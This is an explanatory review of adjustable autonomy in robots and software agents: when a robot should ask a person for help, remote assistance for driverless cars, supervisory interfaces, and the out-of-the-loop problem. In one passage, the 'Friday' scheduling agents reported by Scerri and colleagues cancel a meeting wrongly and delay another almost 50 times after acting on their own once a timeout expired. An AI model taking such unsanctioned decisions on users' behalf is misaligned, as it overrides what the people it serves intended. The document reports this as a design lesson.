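- Person takes over: 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (150 + 100) = 107.5 seconds

The robot should therefore ask for help after one failure. That gives the value of R for the choice at the start:

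- Robot tries first: 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × (120 + 107.5) = 101.9 seconds
- Person tries first: 107.5 seconds, as before

So the robot should make the first attempt and call the person if it fails.

This assumes that the person can start at once. If they were doing something else and need 30 seconds to work out what is going on, each of their attempts takes 30 seconds longer. Their expected time rises to 139 seconds, so the robot should try again by itself. The same is true whenever the person needs more than about 23 seconds. Sellner and colleagues measured this delay in a separate experiment so that the model could include it.

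However, the robot's estimate of 132 seconds assumes that a third attempt cannot fail. If the records had one more row, and the chance of success after two failures was also 0.40, trying again would take an expected 175 seconds, and asking would be better even with the 30-second delay. The optimistic assumption matters because a robot that has failed once has a 60% chance of reaching the end of its records. A new robot with few records would therefore ask for help too rarely, although it probably needs help the most.

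### Novices and time limits

Averages work for an expert whose times have settled. For a novice, the software predicted the next time by fitting a logarithmic curve to their times so far, which was more accurate than using a linear, quadratic or exponential curve. Performance generally leveled off after 15 to 20 attempts at a task, and the software then switched to averages.

Suppose a novice's nth attempt takes 300 − 65 ln(n) seconds. The first takes 300 seconds, the tenth 150 and the twentieth 105. In the example above, the expected time for a robot that has failed once to finish by itself is 132 seconds, so the software would not call this novice until their 14th attempt, which they can't reach without being called for the first 13. The rule minimizes the time for the current task and doesn't count the benefit of practice, so new operators would need to train separately.

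The software also has to detect when an attempt has failed. Some failures are physical, such as a beam wedged at an angle or a camera search that ends without finding its target. An attempt also counts as failed if it takes too long. The time limit is the average time for whoever is in control, plus an adjustable multiple of the standard deviation of their past times. If a person averages 100 seconds with a standard deviation of 20, and the multiple is 2, the software treats the attempt as a failure after 140 seconds and compares the expected times again.

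### Faults in the rule

Sellner and colleagues reported several faults, including that operators had trouble handing tasks back. As a possible remedy, the researchers considered letting operators say they were unwilling to do a task at all.

The software also credited whoever finished the task. Suppose a person spends 140 seconds getting a beam almost into place, runs out of time, and the robot pushes it the last centimeter in five seconds. The software would record a failure for the person and a very fast success for the robot. Over time this would make the robot look better than it is. One solution is to keep separate averages for attempts that follow the other party's failure.

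The software also failed to account for how busy the operator was. Two robots could ask for help at once, each calculating as if the operator were free. In the example without the 30-second delay, if the operator needed another minute with a different robot, the expected time for asking would rise to 167.5 seconds, so the robot should try again instead. Sellner and colleagues proposed adding the time needed to clear the operator's queue.

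The rule also counts only time. It treats a failure that bends a beam the same as one that leaves the beam intact if both last equally long, and it counts a minute of the operator's time the same as a minute of the robot's. The researchers considered adding the costs of labor, hardware and repairs but left this for later.

### When the person does not answer

The Trestle calculations assumed that the person would respond. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) deals with people who might not. It describes software assistants, each called Friday, that acted for individual members of a research group at the University of Southern California. Friday could reschedule a meeting if its user was running late, volunteer them to give a presentation, or order their lunch. It often lacked information about where its user was or what they intended, but asking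 constantly would have annoyed them.

An early version of the software agent Friday learned from users' past choices when to decide by itself and when to ask. If it asked and got no answer, it waited indefinitely while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision. As a result, one copy of Friday wrongly canceled the group's weekly research meeting when time ran out, and another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

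Scerri and colleagues' solution was to plan a sequence of transfers in advance. They write H for giving the decision to the human, A for giving it to the software agent, and D for changing the arrangements to gain time, for example by delaying the meeting. H(5)A means that Friday asks its user, waits up to five minutes and then decides. The expected utility of waiting until time T and then letting the agent decide is

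EU = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + (1 − ∫₀ᵀ p(t) dt) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

Here p(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W is the penalty for waiting. The first part covers answers that arrive in time, and the second covers the case where none do.

A simplified example shows why the extra steps help. Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 points, and there is a 60% chance that they answer within five minutes. Waiting that long costs 1 point. If they miss the five minutes and nobody does anything, their answer comes so late that the wasted time costs 20 points. Delaying the meeting costs 2 points and gives the user another 60% chance to answer, with no further cost for waiting. The value of each strategy then depends on how good the agent's own decision would be:

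| Strategy | If the agent's decision is worth 4 | If it is worth −10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: the agent decides | 4.0 | −10.0 |
| H: wait for the user | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| H(5)A: wait five minutes, then the agent decides | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| H(5)DH(5)A: as above, but delay the meeting and ask again first | 7.2 | 5.0 |

A time limit works well if the agent's decision is tolerable. If the agent might make a serious mistake, such as canceling a meeting with the division director (as one Friday agent did), a time limit alone is slightly worse than waiting. Gaining more time then helps much more.

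The assistants ran for over six months and made thousands of decisions about who should be in control. Scerri and colleagues, judging their own system, report that those decisions were consistently sensible. Users sometimes wanted guarantees, so the researchers let them forbid particular actions or require Friday to ask.

The Trestle software could take a task back when time ran out, but it could not rearrange the work while it waited because its task order was fixed. An assembly team that could reorder its tasks might fetch the next beam while the Crane waited for the operator.

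### How many robots one person can help

An operator's response time also depends on how many robots they look after. In *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2001) plotted a robot's effectiveness against the time since the operator last attended to it, and called the result a neglect curve. A teleoperated robot can be very effective but becomes useless almost as soon as the operator turns away. A fully autonomous robot can't be as effective, but its effectiveness stays constant. A robot following waypoints falls in between, because it works well until it runs out of them.

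Goodrich and colleagues treat neglect as a kind of signal delay. An operator who turns from one robot to another delays their own control of the first. Remedies for delay, such as sending the robot goals instead of movement commands, can therefore also let one person manage more robots.

Neglect tolerance is how long a robot can work before its effectiveness falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it working well again. Later work by the same researchers combined the two to estimate fan-out, the number of similar robots that one person can manage:

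fan-out = neglect tolerance / interaction time + 1

If a robot can work for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can manage 10 such robots, a fan-out of 10. The operator helps each robot in turn and returns to the first just as it needs help again. If the operator needs an extra 30 seconds per interaction to regain awareness of the robot's situation, the fan-out drops to 7.

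This is an upper limit, since real robots don't take turns so neatly. If the nine minutes and the one minute are only averages, and the actual times vary randomly (following exponential distributions), a standard queueing model predicts that about 2.5 of the 10 robots will be stopped at any moment, compared with one under perfect timing. The number will be much higher if something makes all the robots need help at the same time.

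### Asking for information or giving up control

A robot may need help because it lacks information or because it can't do the task. If it lacks information, it can ask a question and remain in control. Sellner and colleagues mention an earlier system, by Terrence Fong and his colleagues, in which a robot could ask the operator to clarify a sensor reading but always did the task itself. Answering a question usually takes less effort than steering an arm. But an answer won't help if the robot can't do the task, for example if it knows which hole a block belongs in but can't insert the block.

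*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents a system that chooses between the two kinds of request. A learned control policy proposes several movements, and a second model predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model describes these outcomes in words and estimates which one best fits the instruction, with "none of the above" as an option.

Such models are often overconfident, so Yuan and colleagues calibrate the estimates on tasks with known answers. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of options instead of a single choice. The set should contain the right option with a chosen probability, such as 90%, as long as new tasks resemble the ones used for calibration. The robot then acts on what is in the set:

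- If there is one movement, the robot carries it out.
- If there are several options, it asks a question, such as whether the user meant the left or the right hole.
- If there is only "none of the above," it asks a person to take over, and it later learns from what they did.

Suppose calibration has set the cutoff at 0.2, and the model gives the left hole a probability of 0.5, the right hole 0.4 and "none" 0.1. Both holes stay in the set, so the robot asks which one the user wants. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over methods that don't calibrate the model.

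An earlier system, KnowNo, from *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), applied conformal prediction to a language model's written plans. Yuan and colleagues object that it assumed the robot could carry out whatever plan the user chose. If the robot can't, it might fail even after asking a sensible question and getting a clear answer.

*Assistron* (2026) describes a robot whose learned policy moves its arm toward an object. When the software detects that the arm is about to interact with the object, the person takes over the gripper. Handing over control at this stage makes requests predictable, but the person may have to help with easy grasps as well as hard ones.

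A robot can be uncertain or stuck in a situation where a person could not help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a policy to request help based on both how well the robot is doing alone and how useful help is likely to be. Their robot explores tunnels, and a person helps by placing waypoints. The training data came from 134 simulated runs and included how much new ground the robot covered after each intervention. They compared the policy with a simple alarm that went off if the robot moved less than 4 centimeters in 12 seconds or found no new ground for 10 seconds.

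In simulation and in a study with a physical robot, the learned policy improved exploration and reduced unnecessary requests. It helped novices without making experts perform worse. However, its scoring system could encourage needless requests. During training, the policy earned 1 point for progress at each step, but at least 6 if it asked for help and then made progress, even if the robot would have made the same progress alone. Comparing similar situations with and without help would show how much the person had contributed.

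### Driverless cars

Waymo's driverless cars mainly ask for information. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote staff answer specific requests rather than watch the cars continuously, and that the car can use or reject their advice. Some staff in the United States could also prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour, but the company said this had never happened outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla lets its staff take more control. It told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that they can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

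In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If all the cars were on the road, the fan-out formula implies that each could need an assistant for at most 84 seconds an hour on average. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their cars get help, so nobody outside them can check how close they are to such a limit. Waymo's fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), so the February ratio may be out of date.

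A power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco on December 20, 2025 showed a limit of having robots ask for help. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up, and some cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

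The timing of the requests probably mattered more than the total. If each of the 7,000 crossings had required a 30-second answer, 70 assistants could have handled them all with 50 minutes' work each. But a power cut affects many cars at once, so the requests are not spread over the day. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, as Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out, so staff might have needed to move particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistance treats every car separately.

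The backlog also affected people who needed to reach the company. San Francisco's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency personnel were on hold for 53 minutes at least once. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems partly right, since it was reasonable for any one car to ask for confirmation. But the software's rule for when to ask was also part of the problem, because it didn't account for how many other cars were asking.

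Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was new, and it has since changed them. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars don't need to ask for confirmation at dark intersections, as ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports. The company also says it can bring in more assistants when demand rises, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Telling the fleet works better for a sudden surge in requests, since extra staff take time to start work. But it also removes a human check, so it is safe only if the cars handle dark intersections well by themselves.

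Even a quick answer can be wrong. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board gives a preliminary account of one case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

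The car remained in control, but the assistant's answer effectively made the decision. All seven companies had assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. To do that, a car has to check the answer against what its own sensors detect. This is hardest when the car asked for help because it was unsure what its sensors were detecting. The car could wait for a second opinion if a wrong "No" would be much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes." With a school bus, a wrong "Yes" only keeps the car waiting when the bus's signals are off.

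## Interfaces for seeing and changing who is in control

A person who takes over from a robot needs to know what it was trying to do, how far it got and which steps it still plans to do itself. That information is spread over the three layers. A person can't tell from the schedule that the gripper has closed without grasping anything, or from a list of active skills why the robot needed the battery. The 3T team built displays for every layer, and later worked on ways to keep people from having to watch them.

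### The 1999 TaskBoard interface

Kortenkamp and colleagues designed the TaskBoard's interface for trained users with limited screen space. They wanted users to notice errors quickly and to see both the desired and the actual state of the arm. The interface had five main parts:

| Part | Layer | What the user could see | What the user could change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan window | Planner | Tasks, agents, times and progress | Agents and times, before the work began |
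| Checklist | Sequencer | The steps of each task and their results | Nothing |
| "Show Skills" view | Skill layer | Which skills were active | Nothing |
| Manual-control panels | Skill layer | Controls for the arm | The arm's position |
| Animated 3D arm | Skill layer | The current state of the robot and its surroundings | The pose of a model arm, which the real arm could then copy |

The checklist showed who was responsible for each step. Whenever the sequencer put a step on its agenda, the software automatically added an item with the action, the agent, the settings, the status and, later, the time and duration. In the paper's example, the robot is putting the heat-shielding blanket back. "Grasp blanket" has a completion mark, "move arm" is blue with a box around it because it is in progress, and "ungrasp blanket" is gray because it has not started. The example probably comes from a simulation,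 since the real arm wasn't dexterous enough to replace the blanket, according to the same paper.

Each item also listed the predicted and actual values of whatever the step should have changed. For example, if the robot closes its gripper on a handle 20 millimeters wide, the predicted opening is 20 millimeters. If the actual opening is 2, the user can tell that the gripper missed the handle, which the word "failed" alone would not show.

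The checklist stopped updating when a task ended, which preserved a record of the conditions at that moment for anyone investigating a fault later. But if someone knocked the blanket loose ten minutes afterward, the completion mark would remain, so a user returning from a break would have to check the scene directly.

The "Level of Autonomy" button let the user take control and give it back. It sent a request to the sequencer rather than connecting the user directly to the motors, and the sequencer stopped its task safely before switching to the skills for manual control.

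This arrangement hands over control cleanly, but only if the software is working. All the skills ran in a single process, so if one of them hung, the others could stop running too, including those that carried the user's commands. A "status" button showed whether each subsystem was running, which would help a user diagnose the problem but could not replace an emergency stop that works without the software.

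Kortenkamp and colleagues do not describe any test of whether these displays helped anyone. Dorais and colleagues report that astronauts reacted positively to the team's earlier shuttle-arm software, but that reaction came only from a demonstration. The team could have measured the displays' value by introducing faults and timing how long astronauts took to find them with and without the predicted values on the screen.

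### Sparing people from constant watching

Schreckenghost, in *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy*, describes a fourth layer for 3T, the interaction layer. This layer gathers information from the other three so a person can supervise several automated systems in different places. Its tools let people monitor current work, review what happened while nobody was watching, and intervene. By 1999 the team had built reusable interfaces to the sequencer and the skill layer.

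A person could intervene by carrying out one of the sequencer's tasks or by editing its memory. Editing the memory directly addresses the context registration problem, because someone who has loosened the cover bolts can record that they are loose even if no sensor can detect it. Editing is also risky, because the robot may act on a mistaken entry.

Schreckenghost reports that the team in the 91-day life-support test had to modify the control software so that it would report its actions and their intended effects, answer people's requests for information, and let them start tasks by hand. Users needed to intervene because of novel or uncontrollable events, missing instruments, safety, and their own preference for different tactics. Software that calls a person only after a failure would miss cases where the user simply prefers another tactic, since nothing has gone wrong. The monitoring software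 ran separately from the control software, so people still received warnings during manual control.

Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues, in *Supporting group interaction among humans and autonomous agents*, took this further by treating the crew as "on call." Crew members would spend most of their time on other work, such as science, and each would have a software assistant to decide which events they needed to hear about. The assistant would make two decisions:

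- **Whether to notify.** This depends on the person's current role and preferences. Preferences cannot remove notices that the organization requires.
- **How to notify.** This depends on whether the person is online, which device they are using, and whether they prefer sound, a graphic or an email.

Suppose a pump fails just after the planner has moved responsibility for life support from one astronaut to another. The software should alert the second astronaut without waking the first. It can do this only if it has a record of the change. If the two had agreed to swap duties without entering the swap in the software, it would alert the wrong person.

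The design also let crew members set up temporary alerts during an unusual situation, and it included rules for resolving conflicts when two people tried to command the same equipment. The researchers had not yet evaluated the design, and they left for future work the question of how intrusively to interrupt someone.

### Raising automation one step at a time

The same group put the choice of who acts into the written procedures for the International Space Station. Crews normally read an instruction on one display and carried it out on another. In 2008, Schreckenghost and colleagues extended the format of these electronic procedures so that software could perform some of the steps.

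Whoever writes the procedure marks each instruction as manual, automated or "mixed," meaning that either a person or the software can do it. Before running the procedure, the operator chooses a setting within those limits: manual, automated, or automated with consent. An instruction without a setting uses its step's setting, and a step without one uses the procedure's. An operator can therefore set a whole procedure to automated but keep one delicate instruction manual.

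The procedure contains both the manual and the automated method from the start, so NASA does not have to recertify it when a setting is changed. A cautious crew could begin with everything manual, automate routine readings after a few weeks, and automate commands later. The crew could also return to manual control in special circumstances.

The hard part was writing down what people already knew. Existing procedures listed steps in order but did not show whether the order mattered. An operator may have to close one valve before opening another, but other steps may be listed in a particular order only because it is easier to remember. Flight controllers learned the difference in training, but software needs explicit conditions, which can also help a person doing the step by hand.

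Schreckenghost and colleagues tested a procedure for a tripped power switch on a detailed simulator of the station. They ran it once with all 16 steps manual and once with eight automated. Both runs succeeded, and the second seemed faster, though they call this evidence "anecdotal." They attribute the gain to the operator not having to find the right display for each reading or command. A manual interface that opened the right display automatically might have saved much of that time, so the test doesn't show how much the automation itself contributed.

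They also wrote 16 procedures for Centaur, a humanoid robot with a wheeled base that people commanded over a delay of 5 to 10 seconds. They had evaluated five of these procedures when the paper was written. On the space station, operators usually confirm that one command has worked before sending the next. For Centaur, the team was exploring whether to queue several commands instead. Queuing saves time, but someone who consents to a whole queue approves the later commands before seeing what the earlier ones did.

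### Autonomy first or interdependence first

In 1999, Peter Bonasso, one of 3T's main developers, proposed designing the machine and its control software for full autonomy, then relaxing that requirement at each level, starting with the highest. On the TaskBoard, this would mean first building a robot that does as much as it can alone, then letting people change its plan, then take over steps, and finally move the arm. The proposal came from the team's experience since 1994, when they began to find that people repeatedly needed to intervene, sometimes even by teleoperating machines that were meant to run by themselves.

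In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argue that levels of autonomy are "incomplete and insufficient" as a model for designing complex human-machine teams. They propose coactive design instead, which starts from how people and machines depend on each other. Several of these researchers knew the difficulties of adjustable autonomy well from years of working on it.

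A system that reassigns tasks has to decide what to change and when. The main difficulty, according to *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), is predicting how a change will affect everyone else's work. If a person takes over a grasp, the robot now depends on them to finish it, tell it when the grasp is done, and leave the arm somewhere it can continue from. A setting that names the person as the agent doesn't specify any of these requirements.

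Johnson and colleagues distinguish hard dependencies, which the team must satisfy to do the job, from soft ones, which offer a chance to do it better. Satisfying one dependency can create another. For example, a blind person who relies on a guide dog to navigate also needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

The TaskBoard had both hard and soft dependencies. Removing the blanket was a hard dependency because the robot could not do it and needed a person. Finding the battery handle was a soft dependency because the robot could usually do it alone, but a person who noticed glare on the metal might have been able to point out the handle. The level-of-autonomy setting works well for the blanket, but it doesn't let a person give a hint, because it only sets who does each step. With coactive design, the programmers would plan for such help from the start. It requires that people and robots can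 observe what the others are doing, predict what they will do next, and direct each other's work.

A defender of 3T could reply that it already met much of this requirement. People could observe the robot's work through the checklist, predict it from the plan, and direct it with the "Replan" and "Level of Autonomy" buttons. The planner could also represent a joint task, such as the robot holding up a crystal for as long as the expert needed to inspect it. Designing for autonomy first also requires programmers to write the tests that later make human steps easy to add, and the resulting robot can carry on if nobody answers.

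Supporters of coactive design can best answer by pointing to the life-support test, in which the 3T team had to modify its existing control software to give people the information they needed. Programmers who expect a robot to act alone have no reason to make it display the grasps it rejected, for example, but a person can only suggest a better grasp if they know which ones the robot has considered.

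Bonasso's principle is sensible for a system that must run unattended for months, as long as its designers decide early what it will report. Coactive design makes more sense when people will help constantly, because nearly every function then needs a way to accept help. The robot can be just as autonomous, but its designers must predict which kinds of help will be useful, and they can get this wrong as easily as they can choose the wrong levels.

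### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

From 2013 to 2015, the U.S. defense research agency DARPA ran a contest for disaster-response robots that tested both approaches under demanding conditions. In the Finals, robots had to drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, perform a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. DARPA deliberately degraded the link between the robots and their operators. According to The Robot Report, there was no standard for the human-robot interface.

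The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), where Johnson worked, used coactive design. Team TROOPER, which Lockheed Martin supported, was closer to Bonasso's principle. Its operator set a high-level goal, and the software assembled a chain of subtasks and built a new chain if one failed. The operator could intervene at any stage and adjust any control layer, and was expected to do more as confidence in the automation fell. TRACLabs, the company behind much of the work on 3T, also competed, with new software. All three teams used the same model of humanoid, Atlas, in simulation for the first event and in reality for the others. Their scores were:

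| Event | Maximum | IHMC | TRACLabs | TROOPER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virtual Robotics Challenge, June 2013 | 60 | 52 | 30 | 24 |
| Trials, December 2013 | 32 | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| Finals, June 2015 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

IHMC won the virtual contest, which had 26 teams from eight countries, and came second in the other two events. In the Finals, it was one of three teams out of 23 to complete all eight tasks.

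These are impressive results for coactive design, and because the teams used the same robot, differences in hardware can't explain them. But Johnson and colleagues go too far when they call the virtual contest an excellent evaluation of different approaches to human-machine design. The teams also differed in their walking software, their operators' skill and how much they practiced. IHMC had specialized in walking robots for years, and a robot that falls on the rubble loses points however good its displays are. The same three teams finished in the same order each time, so luck probably doesn't explain the gap, but a lasting advantage in walking could explain it as well as a better interface could.

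Norton, Ober and colleagues studied operator interfaces in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2017). They watched operators from 20 of the 23 teams in their control rooms and all 23 robots on the course. They recorded each team's control methods, operator strategies and how its interface combined sensor data. They then compared these with the number of attempts, the time taken and the critical incidents in each task.

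Teams tended to do better if they balanced the work between operator and robot according to what each could do. Having several displays that combined data from different sensors, with adjustable points of view, also helped. For instance, an operator might overlay a laser scan on a camera image to line up the hand with a valve, then switch to a view from above to check the robot's feet. Boston Engineering's *Human-Robot Interaction (HRI) Guidelines and Best Practices* also recommends using few operators and maintaining awareness of the situation with as little bandwidth as possible.

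These findings are useful suggestions for designers, but they are correlations. A team with the time and skill to build several good displays probably also had time to improve its robot's balance. With only 20 teams and many characteristics, some patterns could also have arisen by chance. Across 20 independent tests of characteristics that had no effect, each at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 64%.

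An experiment could isolate the effect of the interface by keeping the robot, its software and the tasks the same. Each operator would use several interfaces in random order, perhaps one with a level-of-autonomy switch and another that also accepted hints. The experimenters would measure how quickly operators noticed faults and how many tasks they completed.

### Recent interfaces

Recent space interfaces closely connect the display to the robot's knowledge, which Schmaus and colleagues say makes their tablet intuitive. But the astronaut can select only what the robot has recognized. According to Robohub, harsh lighting on planetary surfaces makes recognition difficult even for the best software. If the robot doesn't recognize a toolbox that the astronaut can see in the video, the astronaut needs another way to command it, such as Surface Avatar's direct control, which astronauts used until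 2025.

In 2025, Jetter and colleagues proposed that teams sharing responsibility for a robot vary each operator's immersion as well as their level of control. One person might wear a headset to guide a difficult grasp while another follows the whole mission on an ordinary screen. The idea is promising because the best view for steering a robot's hand is poor for supervising a schedule. But if several people can change their own level of control, each also needs to see who is currently controlling the robot. The proposal is a position paper, so it includes no measurements of whether people would keep track of this.

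The 2026 construction study by Chen, Xu and colleagues measured performance under different ways of dividing the work. It did not compare displays, so it doesn't show how much a better display would have helped the people who steered by themselves.

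## Operators who have lost track of the situation

An operator with clear displays and full authority to take over can still make things worse if they don't know what has been happening. The engineer Mica Endsley gave this kind of knowledge, situation awareness, its best-known definition, which has three levels. Suppose one of Carnegie Mellon's assembly robots stops while docking a beam and asks for help. The operator needs to:

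1. perceive what is there, for example that the beam is touching the node and the arm has stopped
2. understand what it means, in this case that the beam has jammed at an angle
3. predict what will happen next, such as the node rolling away if the Crane lets go

An operator can succeed at one level and fail at the next. For example, an operator who sees the beam touching the node but mistakenly thinks it is fully inserted will tell the robot to release it.

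People who have been watching automation are slower and less accurate when they must take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. They may not notice that the system has failed, and once they do, they may need time to understand what state it is in. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of a Boeing 747 whose autopilot kept compensating for a gradually failing engine. The pilot was unaware until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the jet fell thousands of feet toward the Pacific before the crew recovered it.

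### Freezing a task to ask questions

Endsley measures awareness by stopping a simulation at random moments and blanking the displays. The person then quickly answers questions about all three levels, such as where the beam is, why it stopped and what the Crane will do next. The experimenters compare the answers with the simulator's record.

Freezing the task and blanking the screen to question operators can reveal a mistaken belief before it causes an error, and operators can't prepare because they don't know when the freeze will come. But experimenters must be able to stop the task, which rules out most real operations. The method also tests what operators remember without the screen. An operator who has forgotten the gripper's position but knows exactly where to find it might do the job well despite answering the questions badly.

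Researchers can instead ask people to rate their own awareness, but someone who missed a failure doesn't know they missed it. They can also infer poor awareness from mistakes, such as following bad advice from a computer, but a person may make the same mistake through haste or lack of skill.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why operators of automated industrial plants often struggled to take over. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. The hardest of these is dealing with abnormal conditions, and automation takes away the routine work that would have prepared the operator for it.

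Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. After a long period of only monitoring the process, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. They may also be unable to tell whether an unusual reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction. Something has usually gone wrong by the time operators take over, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than normal.

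Operators need time to learn the current state of a process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act on much less information. Deeper knowledge of how the plant behaves develops only through use. Bainbridge therefore worried that early automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack this experience.

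Bainbridge didn't think that watching more closely would help, because even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if an alarm fails. Kaber and Endsley describe an airliner that crashed on takeoff in Detroit in 1987 with its flaps and slats set wrongly. The crew had relied on a warning system that didn't work, and only one person on board survived. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

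Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for its effects, as the 747's autopilot did. Bainbridge therefore recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. A robot arm that needs more and more force to follow its path should report this while it can still move.

She suggested preserving operators' skills by letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) builds on her argument and calls human variability an indispensable asset, without which few of the field's usual solutions would work.

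Bainbridge based her argument on earlier studies and examples from industry, and her paper reports no new experiment. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, concluded that the problems she described remained despite decades of research and accident investigations. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over as a system becomes more capable and reliable. An operator whose robot needs help twice a year instead of twice a day no longer gets regular practice.

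### Testing what happens when automation fails

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris studied the out-of-the-loop problem with a simulated car-navigation task, in which an expert system helped people choose routes. The conditions ranged from manual choice to full automation. In between, the system could recommend a route, act with the person's agreement, or act unless the person objected. The expert system then failed, and people had to choose routes on their own.

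People who had been using full automation took longer to decide after the failure than those who had been working manually. They still knew the facts on the screen but were less clear about what these meant for the choice of route. This loss of understanding was smaller when people had kept some control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it, which can happen even to someone who is paying attention.

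Kaber and Endsley then compared ten levels of automation. They divided the work into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and assigned each part to the person, the computer or both. Thirty students had to eliminate colored boxes that moved toward the center of a screen at different speeds. Nobody could eliminate them all, so the students had to decide which ones mattered most.

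Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation stopped three times and the student had to work manually for a minute. The other two had three freezes each, with questions about awareness. Four of the ten levels show how mixed the results were:

| Level | What the person did | Normal performance | Performance after a failure | Understanding of the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
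| Manual control | Everything | Missed the most boxes | Not applicable | Worse |
| Action support | Planned, chose, and helped carry out each action | Handled many boxes | Better | Worse |
| Batch processing | Planned and queued boxes for the computer | Handled many boxes | Worse | Worse |
| Automated decision making | Helped generate plans; the computer chose and acted | Missed few boxes but handled fewer | Worse | Better |

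Taking part in each action helped people recover from a failure. Those who had been queuing boxes in advance recovered more slowly, and Kaber and Endsley suggest that these people were concentrating on future boxes instead of the current state of the screen. Anyone who queues commands for a robot faces the same risk.

Students understood priorities and progress better at several levels where the computer chose the strategy or shared the choice, including full automation, which conflicts with the 1995 experiment. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to workload, since students who had to plan, choose and monitor had little time left to take in the screen. The 1995 route-choice task may have left manual operators more time to think. If so, automation can improve comprehension when people are overloaded and reduce it when they are not, but neither experiment varied workload separately to test this.

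The students who worked with automated decision making also understood the task well but took over badly, so good answers during a freeze don't guarantee a good takeover. The samples were small. Thirty students did four trials each, which makes 120 trials, or 12 per level if the levels were evenly represented, and only half of those included questions about awareness. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) also reports that automating implementation helped normal work but hurt recovery. It apparently describes the same experiment, so it isn't separate confirmation.

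### Combining 18 experiments

Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a larger body of evidence, a 2014 meta-analysis in which Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results in the same way, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. Leaving ties aside, their measure, Kendall's tau, is

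tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs in which the more automated system had the higher result, and D is the number in which it had the lower one. If three systems make three pairs, and more automation gives a higher result in two of them, tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. A value of 1 means that more automation always gave a higher result, and −1 means that it always gave a lower one. The averages were:

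| Measure | Number of experiments | Average tau |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

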